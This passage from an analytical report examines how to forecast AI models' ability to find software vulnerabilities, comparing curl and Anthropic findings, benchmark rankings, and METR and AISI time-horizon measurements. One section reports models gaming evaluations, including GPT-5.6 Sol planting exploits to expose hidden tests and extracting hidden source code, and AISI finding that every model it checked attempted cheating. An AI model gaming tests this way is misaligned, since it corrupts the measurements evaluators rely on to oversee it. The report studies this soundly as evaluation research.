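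The two results are closer than they look, because another 36 of the 45 curl reports described real bugs that the maintainers didn't consider vulnerabilities. In total, 41 reports, or 91%, pointed to a real problem. Anthropic's 94.2% also includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside what the program is meant to protect against. The curl reports may have been checked less than those in Anthropic's figure, and curl's maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, a forecast of "confirmed flaws" could be wrong by a factor of eight, depending on who confirms them.

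Severity ratings differ in the same way. The contractors who checked the 198 reports in April gave the same rating as Claude in 89% of cases. But among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% at those levels.

Outsiders can't resolve most of these questions, because Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds it "fishy" that so few of the flaws have patches and objects that the public has to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when its ledger listed only 202. The ledger is still a partial safeguard, because for each finding Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the details, which will let outsiders check later that Anthropic didn't change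 them. By November the ledger held 7,349 entries. These will show that Anthropic had written up the findings by a certain date, but not that every one is a vulnerability.

### Whether flaws are running out

Discoveries in a program should eventually slow down, since the first searches remove the flaws that are easiest to find. Mythos's first scan of curl, in May 2026, found only the one minor flaw mentioned earlier. Stenberg (2026) concluded that Mythos was not clearly better than earlier AI tools, but noted that those tools had more and easier bugs to find. The earlier tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes. Mythos's low count may therefore be due as much to searching after them as to its ability.

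But people kept finding flaws in curl. Its maintainers had published 188 CVEs over nearly three decades by May 2026, and they confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and late November 2026. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release fixed 22, one of them serious enough that the maintainers brought the release forward. Publicity probably contributed, because AISLE says Stenberg's article about Mythos prompted a wave of research on curl. Nearly all recent reports have involved AI, but they come from many people using different models and scaffolds, so the total can't be matched to any one model's time horizon.

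Failed searches would help show whether flaws are becoming harder to find, but companies rarely publish them. If a company searches 20 programs and announces only the three in which it found serious flaws, its success rate looks far higher than it is. Stenberg reported such failures on August 24, 2026, writing that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security had an empty list of findings. AISLE then scanned curl and sent 29 reports. Fort writes that within days the maintainers had accepted six of them as new CVEs, all low severity.

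This is good evidence that the system around a model matters, because the frontier companies' result was public before AISLE started. But Mythos may still have been able to find those six flaws. The setup may have kept leading it to the same parts of the code, and Anthropic's own service found five more vulnerabilities in November, possibly with a newer model or in newer code. Fort doesn't say what AISLE's scan cost or which models it used, and AISLE has no reason to publicise scans that found nothing.

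### What the Berkeley rankings measure

The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps a tracker that compares AI systems by the public CVEs credited to them. According to Fort, the tracker ranks the systems in eight categories, and AISLE leads three: total confirmed vulnerabilities, variety of flaw types, and coverage of the most dangerous types. Anthropic and Google lead one category each.

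AISLE, a small company without a frontier model of its own, leads the overall count. That would be unexpected if the time horizon of the best available model determined discovery, so the ranking supports Fort's emphasis on systems. However, AISLE's system uses many models, including some of Anthropic's, so the ranking does not compare small models with large ones.

Ranking by public CVEs also favours AISLE's way of working. AISLE has been reporting flaws since mid-2025, and many have their own CVEs. Mythos's 271 Firefox flaws share a few CVEs with other bugs, and Glasswing's partners may not have published many of theirs. CVE totals also don't reflect the money or time spent. Readers could learn more about systems and models from the tracker if it recorded how much each search cost and which model found each flaw.

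### Fixed goals on real systems

Irregular's FrontierCyber avoids several of these problems by giving every model the same goals on the same real software and devices. A goal might be to read data that a phone app should not be able to reach. The systems generally keep their normal defences. Each goal has an automatic check, so no one has to judge whether the result is a vulnerability.

Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did better in every difficulty category except elite, where neither model solved any challenges. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including a memory error in a widely used database that let Astra run commands on the server. At equal prices per token, Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than Sol's.

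The previous generation brought much less progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe flaws that Sol found. Sol's cost per success was about the same or slightly higher. A smooth trend in horizons would not have predicted a small improvement followed by such a large one. But individual models' horizons also vary around the trend, so a proper comparison would need METR's horizons for these three models.

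FrontierCyber has also changed. In that earlier assessment, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. On the later version, the same model solved 15%, raising its score by more than half. Comparing Sol's old score with Astra's new one would therefore overstate the progress between them.

Two of Sol's finds show why holding the goal fixed doesn't isolate task length. By Irregular's estimate, an experienced person would need several days to find and exploit a flaw that let a read-only database user run commands on the server. That looks like the kind of long task METR measures. On a phone, Sol listed every installed app and methodically tested the components that handle downloads, the clipboard and media until it found one that exposed other apps' files. Several copies of a model could have divided much of that search between them.

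### A cleaner measure

A better record would hold the code and the effort fixed and change only the model. Researchers could save copies of a few hundred programs, give each model the same scaffold and the same money to search them, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. The result would be a yield:

$$Y = \frac{\text{distinct vulnerabilities confirmed}}{\text{cost of computing} + \text{cost of review}}$$

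The formula should include review because review can cost more than the search. If each of the 45 reports sent to curl took two hours to assess at $100 an hour, review would cost $9,000, or $1,800 for each of the five accepted vulnerabilities. If a model found the same five but sent half as many reports, review would cost about $900 per vulnerability.

Counting every vulnerability equally would give models as much credit for trivial flaws as for serious ones. Stanford AI Lab has built a benchmark that assigns flaws dollar values from real bug-bounty payments, and researchers could weight new finds in the same way. They would also have to separate gains in ability from the effect of the falling prices described earlier. Assuming the same price per token for every model, as Irregular did in its cost comparison, would remove most of that effect.

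Saved code becomes less useful for testing as maintainers publish fixes, because later models may learn about the flaws in training. Researchers could instead use current code in each round and rerun one older model alongside the new ones. The ratio of a new model's results to the older model's would show how much the new model had improved, even if the number of flaws in the code changed between rounds. The older model must have no internet access, because it could look up recent fixes.

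CyberGym's search of 431 projects is already close to this design. Its results can also be used to estimate how many flaws both models missed. GPT-5 found four of the seven zero-days that GPT-4.1 found. If GPT-5 was equally likely to find any flaw, the 22 it found would be about four-sevenths of the total, so the total would be about 38. Together the two models found 25 different flaws, which would leave about 13. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are easy for both models and others are hard for both.

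But the search would have to be larger than CyberGym's to be useful for forecasting. Suppose a new model has twice the time horizon of an old one. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to the horizon, the new model should find twice as many, and if it grows as the square root of the horizon, about 1.4 times as many. Researchers would need roughly 50 confirmed flaws from the old model and 100 from the new one to distinguish these two possibilities with reasonable confidence.

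## Can task length still be measured for the strongest models?

Comparing vulnerability discoveries with time horizons requires a horizon for each new model, and since spring 2026 that has been hard to get. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public record and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's 50% horizon as about 17.4 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30, so more than half of that interval is above the length of the longest task.

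METR had not added another model when Metavert checked the record on October 6, although AISI had published tests of GPT-6 Astra by late September. That five-month gap was longer than the horizon's doubling time, which was about 129 days according to METR's fit at the time, so for a while the newest measurement was probably out of date by more than one doubling.

### Why perfect scores give no upper limit

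Suppose an invented model attempts six ten-hour tasks once each and solves them all. If *β* is 1, the logistic curve described earlier simplifies to

$$p = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

Each possible horizon *h* then implies a chance of getting this perfect score:

| 50% horizon | Chance of solving one ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 1.6% |
| 30 hours | 75% | 18% |
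| 100 hours | 91% | 56% |
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 94% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The result is good evidence against a horizon of ten hours, but it barely distinguishes 1,000 hours from 10,000. The fit keeps improving as *h* rises, so no finite horizon fits best. The best fit would be 50 hours if the model had failed one task, and 20 hours if it had failed two. One faulty task or one lucky run could therefore change the estimate greatly.

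Six runs at each of six tasks provide much less information than one run at each of 36 tasks, because a model's runs at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs at the same METR task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent.

AISI's hacking suite reaches this limit sooner than METR's because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five. AISI reports that both models' horizons have large upper error bars as a result. Failures on shorter tasks can keep the estimates finite, but the estimates then depend on tasks much shorter than the horizon itself.

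### What the token cap hides

Even these results depended on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI set to keep horizons measurable and comparable. AISI reported in May that without the cap, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate".

Two months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models had a horizon of roughly 14 hours at 80% reliability with a cap of 50 million tokens, up from two hours with the smaller budget. AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and can give a finite estimate even when the data put no upper limit on the horizon. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since it is longer than any task in the suite, and it may depend heavily on the penalty.

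A cap on tokens also changes what the time horizon measures, from whether a model can do a task at all to whether it can do it within the cap. AISI found that when a task takes a person twice as long, a model needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also limits the newest models most, because they gain most from extra tokens.

The token budget also affects the growth rate. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that doubled every four months with the smaller budget would double every two and a half months with the larger one. So the close match between AISI's doubling times for hacking and for METR's software tasks depends partly on the budget AISI chose.

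### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

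The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at METR's recent rate.

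None of the three ways to score cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Discarding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks, so the remaining data does little to limit how high the estimate can go. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That judgement may well be correct, but because it is partly based on the trend, forecasters can't use it to check whether the trend has continued.

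METR's usual rule is also poorly suited to the forecasting question, because finding and exploiting a bug in a test environment is a security skill. Suppose two models are equally good at honest software work, but one is better at exploiting bugs in the tests and sometimes does so instead of solving the task. That model is probably better at finding vulnerabilities, yet METR's rule would give it the shorter horizon.

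AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking evaluations tried to cheat. The Decoder lists rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, so testers can't correct for cheating with a simple adjustment. Long tasks may be especially affected. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

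### How much depends on the analysis

Even without cheating, reasonable researchers can get quite different horizons from the same runs. In March 2026, METR recalculated its results in several ways. Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, was the most sensitive to the choice:

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
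| Correct for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only private tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Use only private tasks and correct the human times | 5.3 hours |

Giving the model extra successes shortens its 50% horizon, which makes the nine-hour figure look like a mistake, but the way the curve is fitted explains it. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve is flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. Counting these failures as successes makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

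The figure is lower on private tasks mostly because they exclude a few public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. If they are, the lower figure mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks listed as longest are therefore more likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the longest horizons. METR could correct for this only approximately. In a November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

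All the figures in the table fall within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from about 5 to 61 hours. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. But several of these choices mainly affect the newest model, so they change the end of the curve, from which forecasters extrapolate.

One way around the shortage of long tasks is to use 80% horizons, which are still short enough for METR's suite to cover. Mythos Preview's was about 3.1 hours, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.7 hours. But 50% and 80% horizons can rank models differently. In Metavert's figures, Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, but a shorter 80% horizon, 70 minutes compared with 90. The intervals overlap so much that neither ranking is reliable.

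### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's results for 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI, mainly from which models solved it, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures they tried.

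When a model's success rate barely falls as tasks get longer, a small improvement can greatly increase the horizon. Suppose a model solves 50% of three-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is three minutes. A new model that does four percentage points better on both has a horizon of 30 minutes, ten times as long.

If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the growth in AISI's 50% horizon between early 2023 and mid-2025 may have required little improvement in the models, because the horizon passed through much of that stretch in those years. A flat stretch would also undermine the formula in which discoveries grow as a fixed power *k* of the horizon. Growth from 3 to 30 minutes might bring far fewer extra discoveries than growth from 30 minutes to five hours, so a value of *k* estimated from early models would be too low for later ones.

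The reanalysis barely changes the horizons of the strongest models, whose new curves almost coincide with METR's. The largest changes are for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. If the line flattens again there, going from 30 hours to 300 could be a small improvement, while if it steepens, models could improve a lot with little change in their horizons.

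### Twelve hours for an expert, ten minutes for a model

All these estimates rely on the assumption that human time is a good measure of difficulty for a machine. One of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks gives reason to doubt this. According to Digital Today, a human expert might need about 12 hours for the task, and GPT-5.5 solved it in 10 minutes 22 seconds.

That is about 70 times as fast. Speed doesn't count towards a model's horizon, but it matters for the view that discovery follows task length, because that view treats expert hours as a sign of a long chain of dependent steps. If each step took the expert five minutes, the task would have 144 steps, and GPT-5.5 would have completed one about every four seconds. It may have done that, or it may have found a much shorter route. For example, a model can take in a lot of a program's machine code at once, while people read it slowly.

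AISI recorded the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that took people longer generally needed more tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. Human time is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work a model must do on average, but a poor guide to any one task.

Some evidence also suggests that a single scale of difficulty is incomplete. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, though some of that is probably chance. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

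Real work may differ even more from the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected of models with similar general ability. The METR horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, but they are estimated from general ability scores, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The gap may be smaller for finding memory errors, which are easy to check automatically, than for choosing where to look or judging severity.

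### Longer tasks and other measures

METR's November 2026 update extended the measurable range by adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Forecasters therefore have a current figure again, but Kinniment and colleagues say the capabilities they track are "getting harder to measure".

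The new range may soon be too short. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon would become 400 hours within a year, so METR would need tasks that take people ten weeks or more. Timing three people on one ten-week task would cost $120,000 at $100 an hour. Testers will be tempted to use expert estimates instead, but these are less accurate. METR found that 80% of estimates came within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt.

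METR (2026) has also reviewed measures that could replace the time horizon. One is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person given the same money. It suits work where models outperform people on small budgets but not on large ones, but it has no finite value once models outperform people at every budget.

Another measure, the cost for a person to reach a given result divided by the cost for a model, can keep rising even after models solve every task in a test. If finding and confirming a flaw would cost $6,000 with an expert and $500 with a model, the ratio is 12. Calculating this ratio for real vulnerabilities would measure discovery directly instead of inferring it from software tasks. However, the ratio would also rise whenever computing became cheaper, even if the model had not improved.

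## Which predictor has forecast better?

Task length (measured by the time horizon), code-reading breadth, computing spent and general ability are four possible predictors of how well AI models will find vulnerabilities. All four have risen for years, and so have hacking results, so each would look like a good predictor if the test were only whether they rose together. Three rules make the test stricter.

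A forecaster must know the predictor's value before the outcome. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public record on May 8, 2026, a month after Anthropic had described what the model could do, so nobody outside the two organisations could have used the model's time horizon to forecast those abilities.

To be useful, a predictor must also forecast better than a simple extrapolation of past scores by date. If hacking scores have been rising by three points a month, that extrapolation predicts a rise of nine points over the next three months.

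Finally, a predictor should distinguish between models released close together, which release date can't do well. The competing predictors are hard to tell apart on this test. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists general-ability scores and METR horizons for 19 models, six of which were released between November 18, 2025 and February 5, 2026. For those six, the rank correlation between score and horizon is 0.94, but release date alone gives 0.84.

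Rank correlations with hacking results would be more useful, but hardly any models have the data needed to calculate them. For example, AISI's expert-level results from spring 2026 cover GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR lists no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, so only the other two models can be used.

One pair of models allows a small test, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, about twice the 5.8 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex. From their general scores, 177.0 and 173.8, Donahue's fitted line implies horizons that differ by a factor of only about 1.2. On hacking tasks, Lyptus measured horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours, so the general score gave the closer prediction. This is weak evidence, because METR's intervals for the two models overlap and the general score for GPT-5.3 Codex rests on only five benchmarks.

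Unlike the other two predictors, breadth and spending describe how people use a model. They can predict that a bigger search will find more vulnerabilities, but they predict no difference between models when a tester gives each one the same code and budget.

### AISI's trend and the models of April 2026

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for hacking was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months later, by which time the trend implied

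$$16 \times 2^{6.2/4.7} \approx 40 \text{ minutes}$$

When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimates of the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which give forecasts of 46 and 38 minutes. AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months gives 28 minutes. Only the eight-month estimate was public before AISI tested Mythos, because AISI didn't publish the faster trend until May.

On the logistic curve with *β* = 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 40 minutes has a 50% horizon of 160 minutes. It would solve an eight-hour task a quarter of the time and six such tasks in a row about once in 4,000 tries. Mythos solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

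This result is weaker evidence against the trend than it appears to be, because the calculation starts from a single model. If Sonnet 4.5 was at half the level of AISI's fitted line, the line implied 80 minutes by April. The six tasks are also a poor sample, and AISI has only a few human timings for them. Some of the tasks may have suited Mythos. AISI also describes its curve as an imperfect model of past results and "not a future prediction".

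AISI later estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of roughly two hours at the same token budget, which is a fairer measure of the error. Two hours is three times the extrapolated 40 minutes, a gap of about seven months at the February rate of progress. On Epoch AI's hacking index, Mythos was also about seven months ahead of the trend. So the extrapolation was probably too low by a factor of about three, which is a large error for a forecast only six months ahead, but much smaller than the six perfect scores suggest.

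METR's software trend wouldn't have helped. Using its doubling time of 4.2 months instead of 4.7 changes the forecast to 45 minutes. General ability did a little better. On the day it announced Mythos, Anthropic published an internal index of general ability on which the model appeared to be above the earlier trend, though Anthropic called the error bars "quite large". The index pointed in the right direction a few days before AISI published its first results, but it gave no figure for hacking.

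AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens in these tests, so the amount of computing used predicts no change between models. Changing one model's budget does test this predictor. Longer tasks need almost proportionally more tokens, so if models failed only because they ran out of tokens, 20 times the budget should lengthen a horizon at least twentyfold. In AISI's tests, that increase lengthened one recent model's horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about four hours, and the horizon at the frontier about sevenfold. The predictor was right that the horizon would lengthen but overestimated the increase by a factor of about three.

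The token budget mattered even more on the 32-step network attack described earlier. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a forecaster who had seen only the results at 10 million tokens would have had no completed attack to extrapolate from.

### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

The next comparison is between the change in METR's horizon and the changes in crashes and exploits. In the data Donahue used, METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That figure includes METR's March 3, 2026 correction of a mistake in the part of its fit that discourages extreme values. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives Mythos a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Estimates published before the March 3 correction aren't comparable with the Mythos figure.

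If Metavert's figure of 17.4 hours for Mythos is right, the horizon grew about 1.45-fold in two months. Over the same period, mild crashes in Anthropic's fixed test rose about 2.3-fold and working Firefox exploits about 90-fold.

The uncertainty in the first of these numbers is enormous. If the errors in the two horizons were independent, the true change could be anything from a fall of two-thirds to a sevenfold rise. METR notes that errors are "a bit smaller" when comparing models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but a bit smaller still leaves a very wide range. The table shows what power *k* of the horizon each hacking result would have to follow for different true changes:

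| True growth in the horizon | *k* for crashes (2.3-fold) | *k* for exploits (90-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3.2 | 17 |
| 1.45-fold | 2.2 | 12 |
| 2.3-fold | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| 7-fold | 0.4 | 2.3 |

The data are consistent with crashes growing in proportion to the horizon, though also with several other relationships. Exploits grew faster than that. The ninetyfold figure is uncertain because Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, and its expected number of successes could have been as high as seven. Even then the rise would be 25-fold, more than three times the largest plausible rise in the horizon. A forecast that assumed exploits would grow in proportion to the horizon would have been far too low.

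Donahue forecast the horizon itself for Mythos on April 7, before METR had published a result. A line fitted through the general scores and horizons of 14 recent models gave about 16 hours. For the 80% horizon, the same line gave 2.7 hours, and METR later measured about 3.1. These are good forecasts, but other curves fitted to a larger set of models gave anything from 7.7 to 27 hours, and Donahue's main line would have put Opus 4.6 at nine hours instead of 12.

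A forecast based only on the date was just as accurate. Starting from 12 hours and applying METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days gives 17 and 19 hours, respectively. General ability therefore met the rule about advance knowledge, but this comparison doesn't show that it improves on a forecast from the date alone.

A forecaster could also have taken *k* from CyberGym's search of 431 projects with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and the 16-hour horizon from Donahue, and would then have expected Mythos to find 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as Opus 4.6. A forecaster who ignored horizons and assumed that finds would keep growing at the same monthly rate would have expected 1.8 times as much. Mythos actually produced 2.2 to 2.4 times as many mild crashes. The forecast based on the date was closer, but the difference between the two is well within the noise, because CyberGym's counts are small and zero-days aren't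 the same as crashes.

The strict form of breadth did worst. It predicts no change between the two models, because both had one run at each of the same 7,000 or so entry points. Its supporters can reasonably reply that a better model recognises more of the flaws it reads, but the forecast then depends on whatever is used to measure the model.

In the same test, Carlini and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model of the same generation as Opus 4.6, and it produced about as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at every level. METR's record has no horizon for Sonnet 4.6. If its horizon is much shorter than 12 hours, the similar crash counts would be evidence against task length as a predictor of discovery.

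### An open-weight model with two different lags

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, is a better test of task length because it did relatively well on short tasks and worse on long ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares it with closed models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on cyber ranges. On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On the 32-step range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

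The open models fell further behind as the chain got longer, which seems to support the view that task length matters, but their hacking horizons would not have predicted this. AISI calculates the horizon from its suite of separate tasks, which take up to 12 hours. A model that matches Opus 4.6 on that suite, from the easiest level to the hardest, should have a similar horizon, so a forecaster would have expected similar results on the range's 20-hour attack.

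A single score for general ability has the same problem, because it can't put a model both four and seven months behind. Computing doesn't explain the split either, since the models had the same token limit on the range, and the ranking on separate tasks stayed the same when AISI raised the limit there to 50 million tokens. The open models were cheaper to run. A full range run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. It is unknown whether 70 runs would get further than one, and they wouldn't if every run stalled at the same step.

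AISI treats the ranges as the weaker evidence because it has so few of them. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That could mean it can't sustain long work, or only that it lacked the skill for one particular step.

Kimi K3, a later open model, doesn't fit the pattern, because it did better on the long chain than on exploit tasks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, and UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested it for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, it completed the 32-step range in one of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 had never completed it. But The Decoder reports that on a set of 41 exploit tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, while the leading US models achieved 20.

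Kimi K3's result is also a small test of using lags to forecast. Mythos Preview first completed the range in April, so a lag of four to seven months would put the first open-weight completion between August and November. Kimi K3 completed it in July, but in only one of ten attempts. By then Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were completing the range consistently, as Epoch AI notes, so Kimi K3 had not caught up. AISI had warned that its measured lag might not hold for jumps as large as those in April.

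### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Of the five cases, this one has the best hacking data and the worst data on time horizons. GPT-6 Astra solved 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, within a few months. Astra's time horizon was reported in November as a working week. If that means 40 hours, it was between one-seventh of Sol's and 3.5 times Sol's, depending on how METR scores Sol's cheating. Whichever ratio is right, Astra's horizon could not have been used to forecast the hacking results, because it was reported about two months after them.

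Astra does have a time horizon of the kind Greenblatt measured, for answers without written reasoning. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, gave a median forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The tasks aren't about security, but the result is relevant because *Think Fast* extrapolated horizons by date, using data up to April 2026, and one model overtook its forecast within months.

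Measures of general ability at least gave forecasters some evidence on launch day. Latent Space reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. A forecaster who saw those scores would have expected the model to be strong in most fields, including hacking. But scores that close to the maximum can't show how large the advance was, and nobody seems to have used them to forecast the hacking results before those came out.

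The amount of computing used would have wrongly predicted that Astra would do worse than Sol, since Astra's successful runs cost much less at the same price per token. Release dates also predicted poorly. Sol had been only slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, so extending that trend would have predicted a smaller improvement than Astra made.

Irregular also gave both models 22 short, self-contained challenges, and these results are awkward for any single predictor:

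| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

On CyScenarioBench's long attacks, by contrast, success more than doubled, as the view based on task length predicts. The first two short categories had little room to improve, but evasion barely improved despite having plenty. Both a sharp rise in the general score and a longer horizon would suggest a gain in evasion, unless it depends on something neither captures.

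### How long Anthropic's lead lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skill. About three weeks later, AISI published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos, though AISI later raised GPT-5.5's count to three. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on expert-level tasks, but The Decoder describes the gap as within the margin of error.

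On AISI's tests, the estimate was wrong by at least five months. It looks better on exploits, where Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. "Similar capabilities" could refer to results on either set of tests, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which test would count, so the forecast is difficult to score.

An average competitor needs about seven months to catch up with a model that is seven months ahead of the trend, so seven months would have been a natural guess in April. But the next model can be better than average, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. It must also have been nearly finished when Anthropic made its estimate. None of the four predictors shows outsiders a rival's unreleased models, so the schedule of upcoming releases may matter more than all four for predicting who will match whom.

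### Forecasts published in advance

Few people have published forecasts of hacking benchmarks that can now be checked. The largest group is the 421 participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025, whose answers Epoch AI compared with what happened. On the capture-the-flag benchmark CyBench, the best score at the start was 35%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 62%, and the result was 82%. Measured in odds, the score rose more than eightfold, compared with the threefold rise forecasters expected.

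The survey's forecasters did worse on this benchmark than on any of the other four. On advanced mathematics, for instance, they forecast 40% and the result was 40.7%. Judging by the reasons they gave, many relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores. The same forecasters put the chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium at 60%. OpenAI did raise it, so their forecast was slightly better than a 50% guess.

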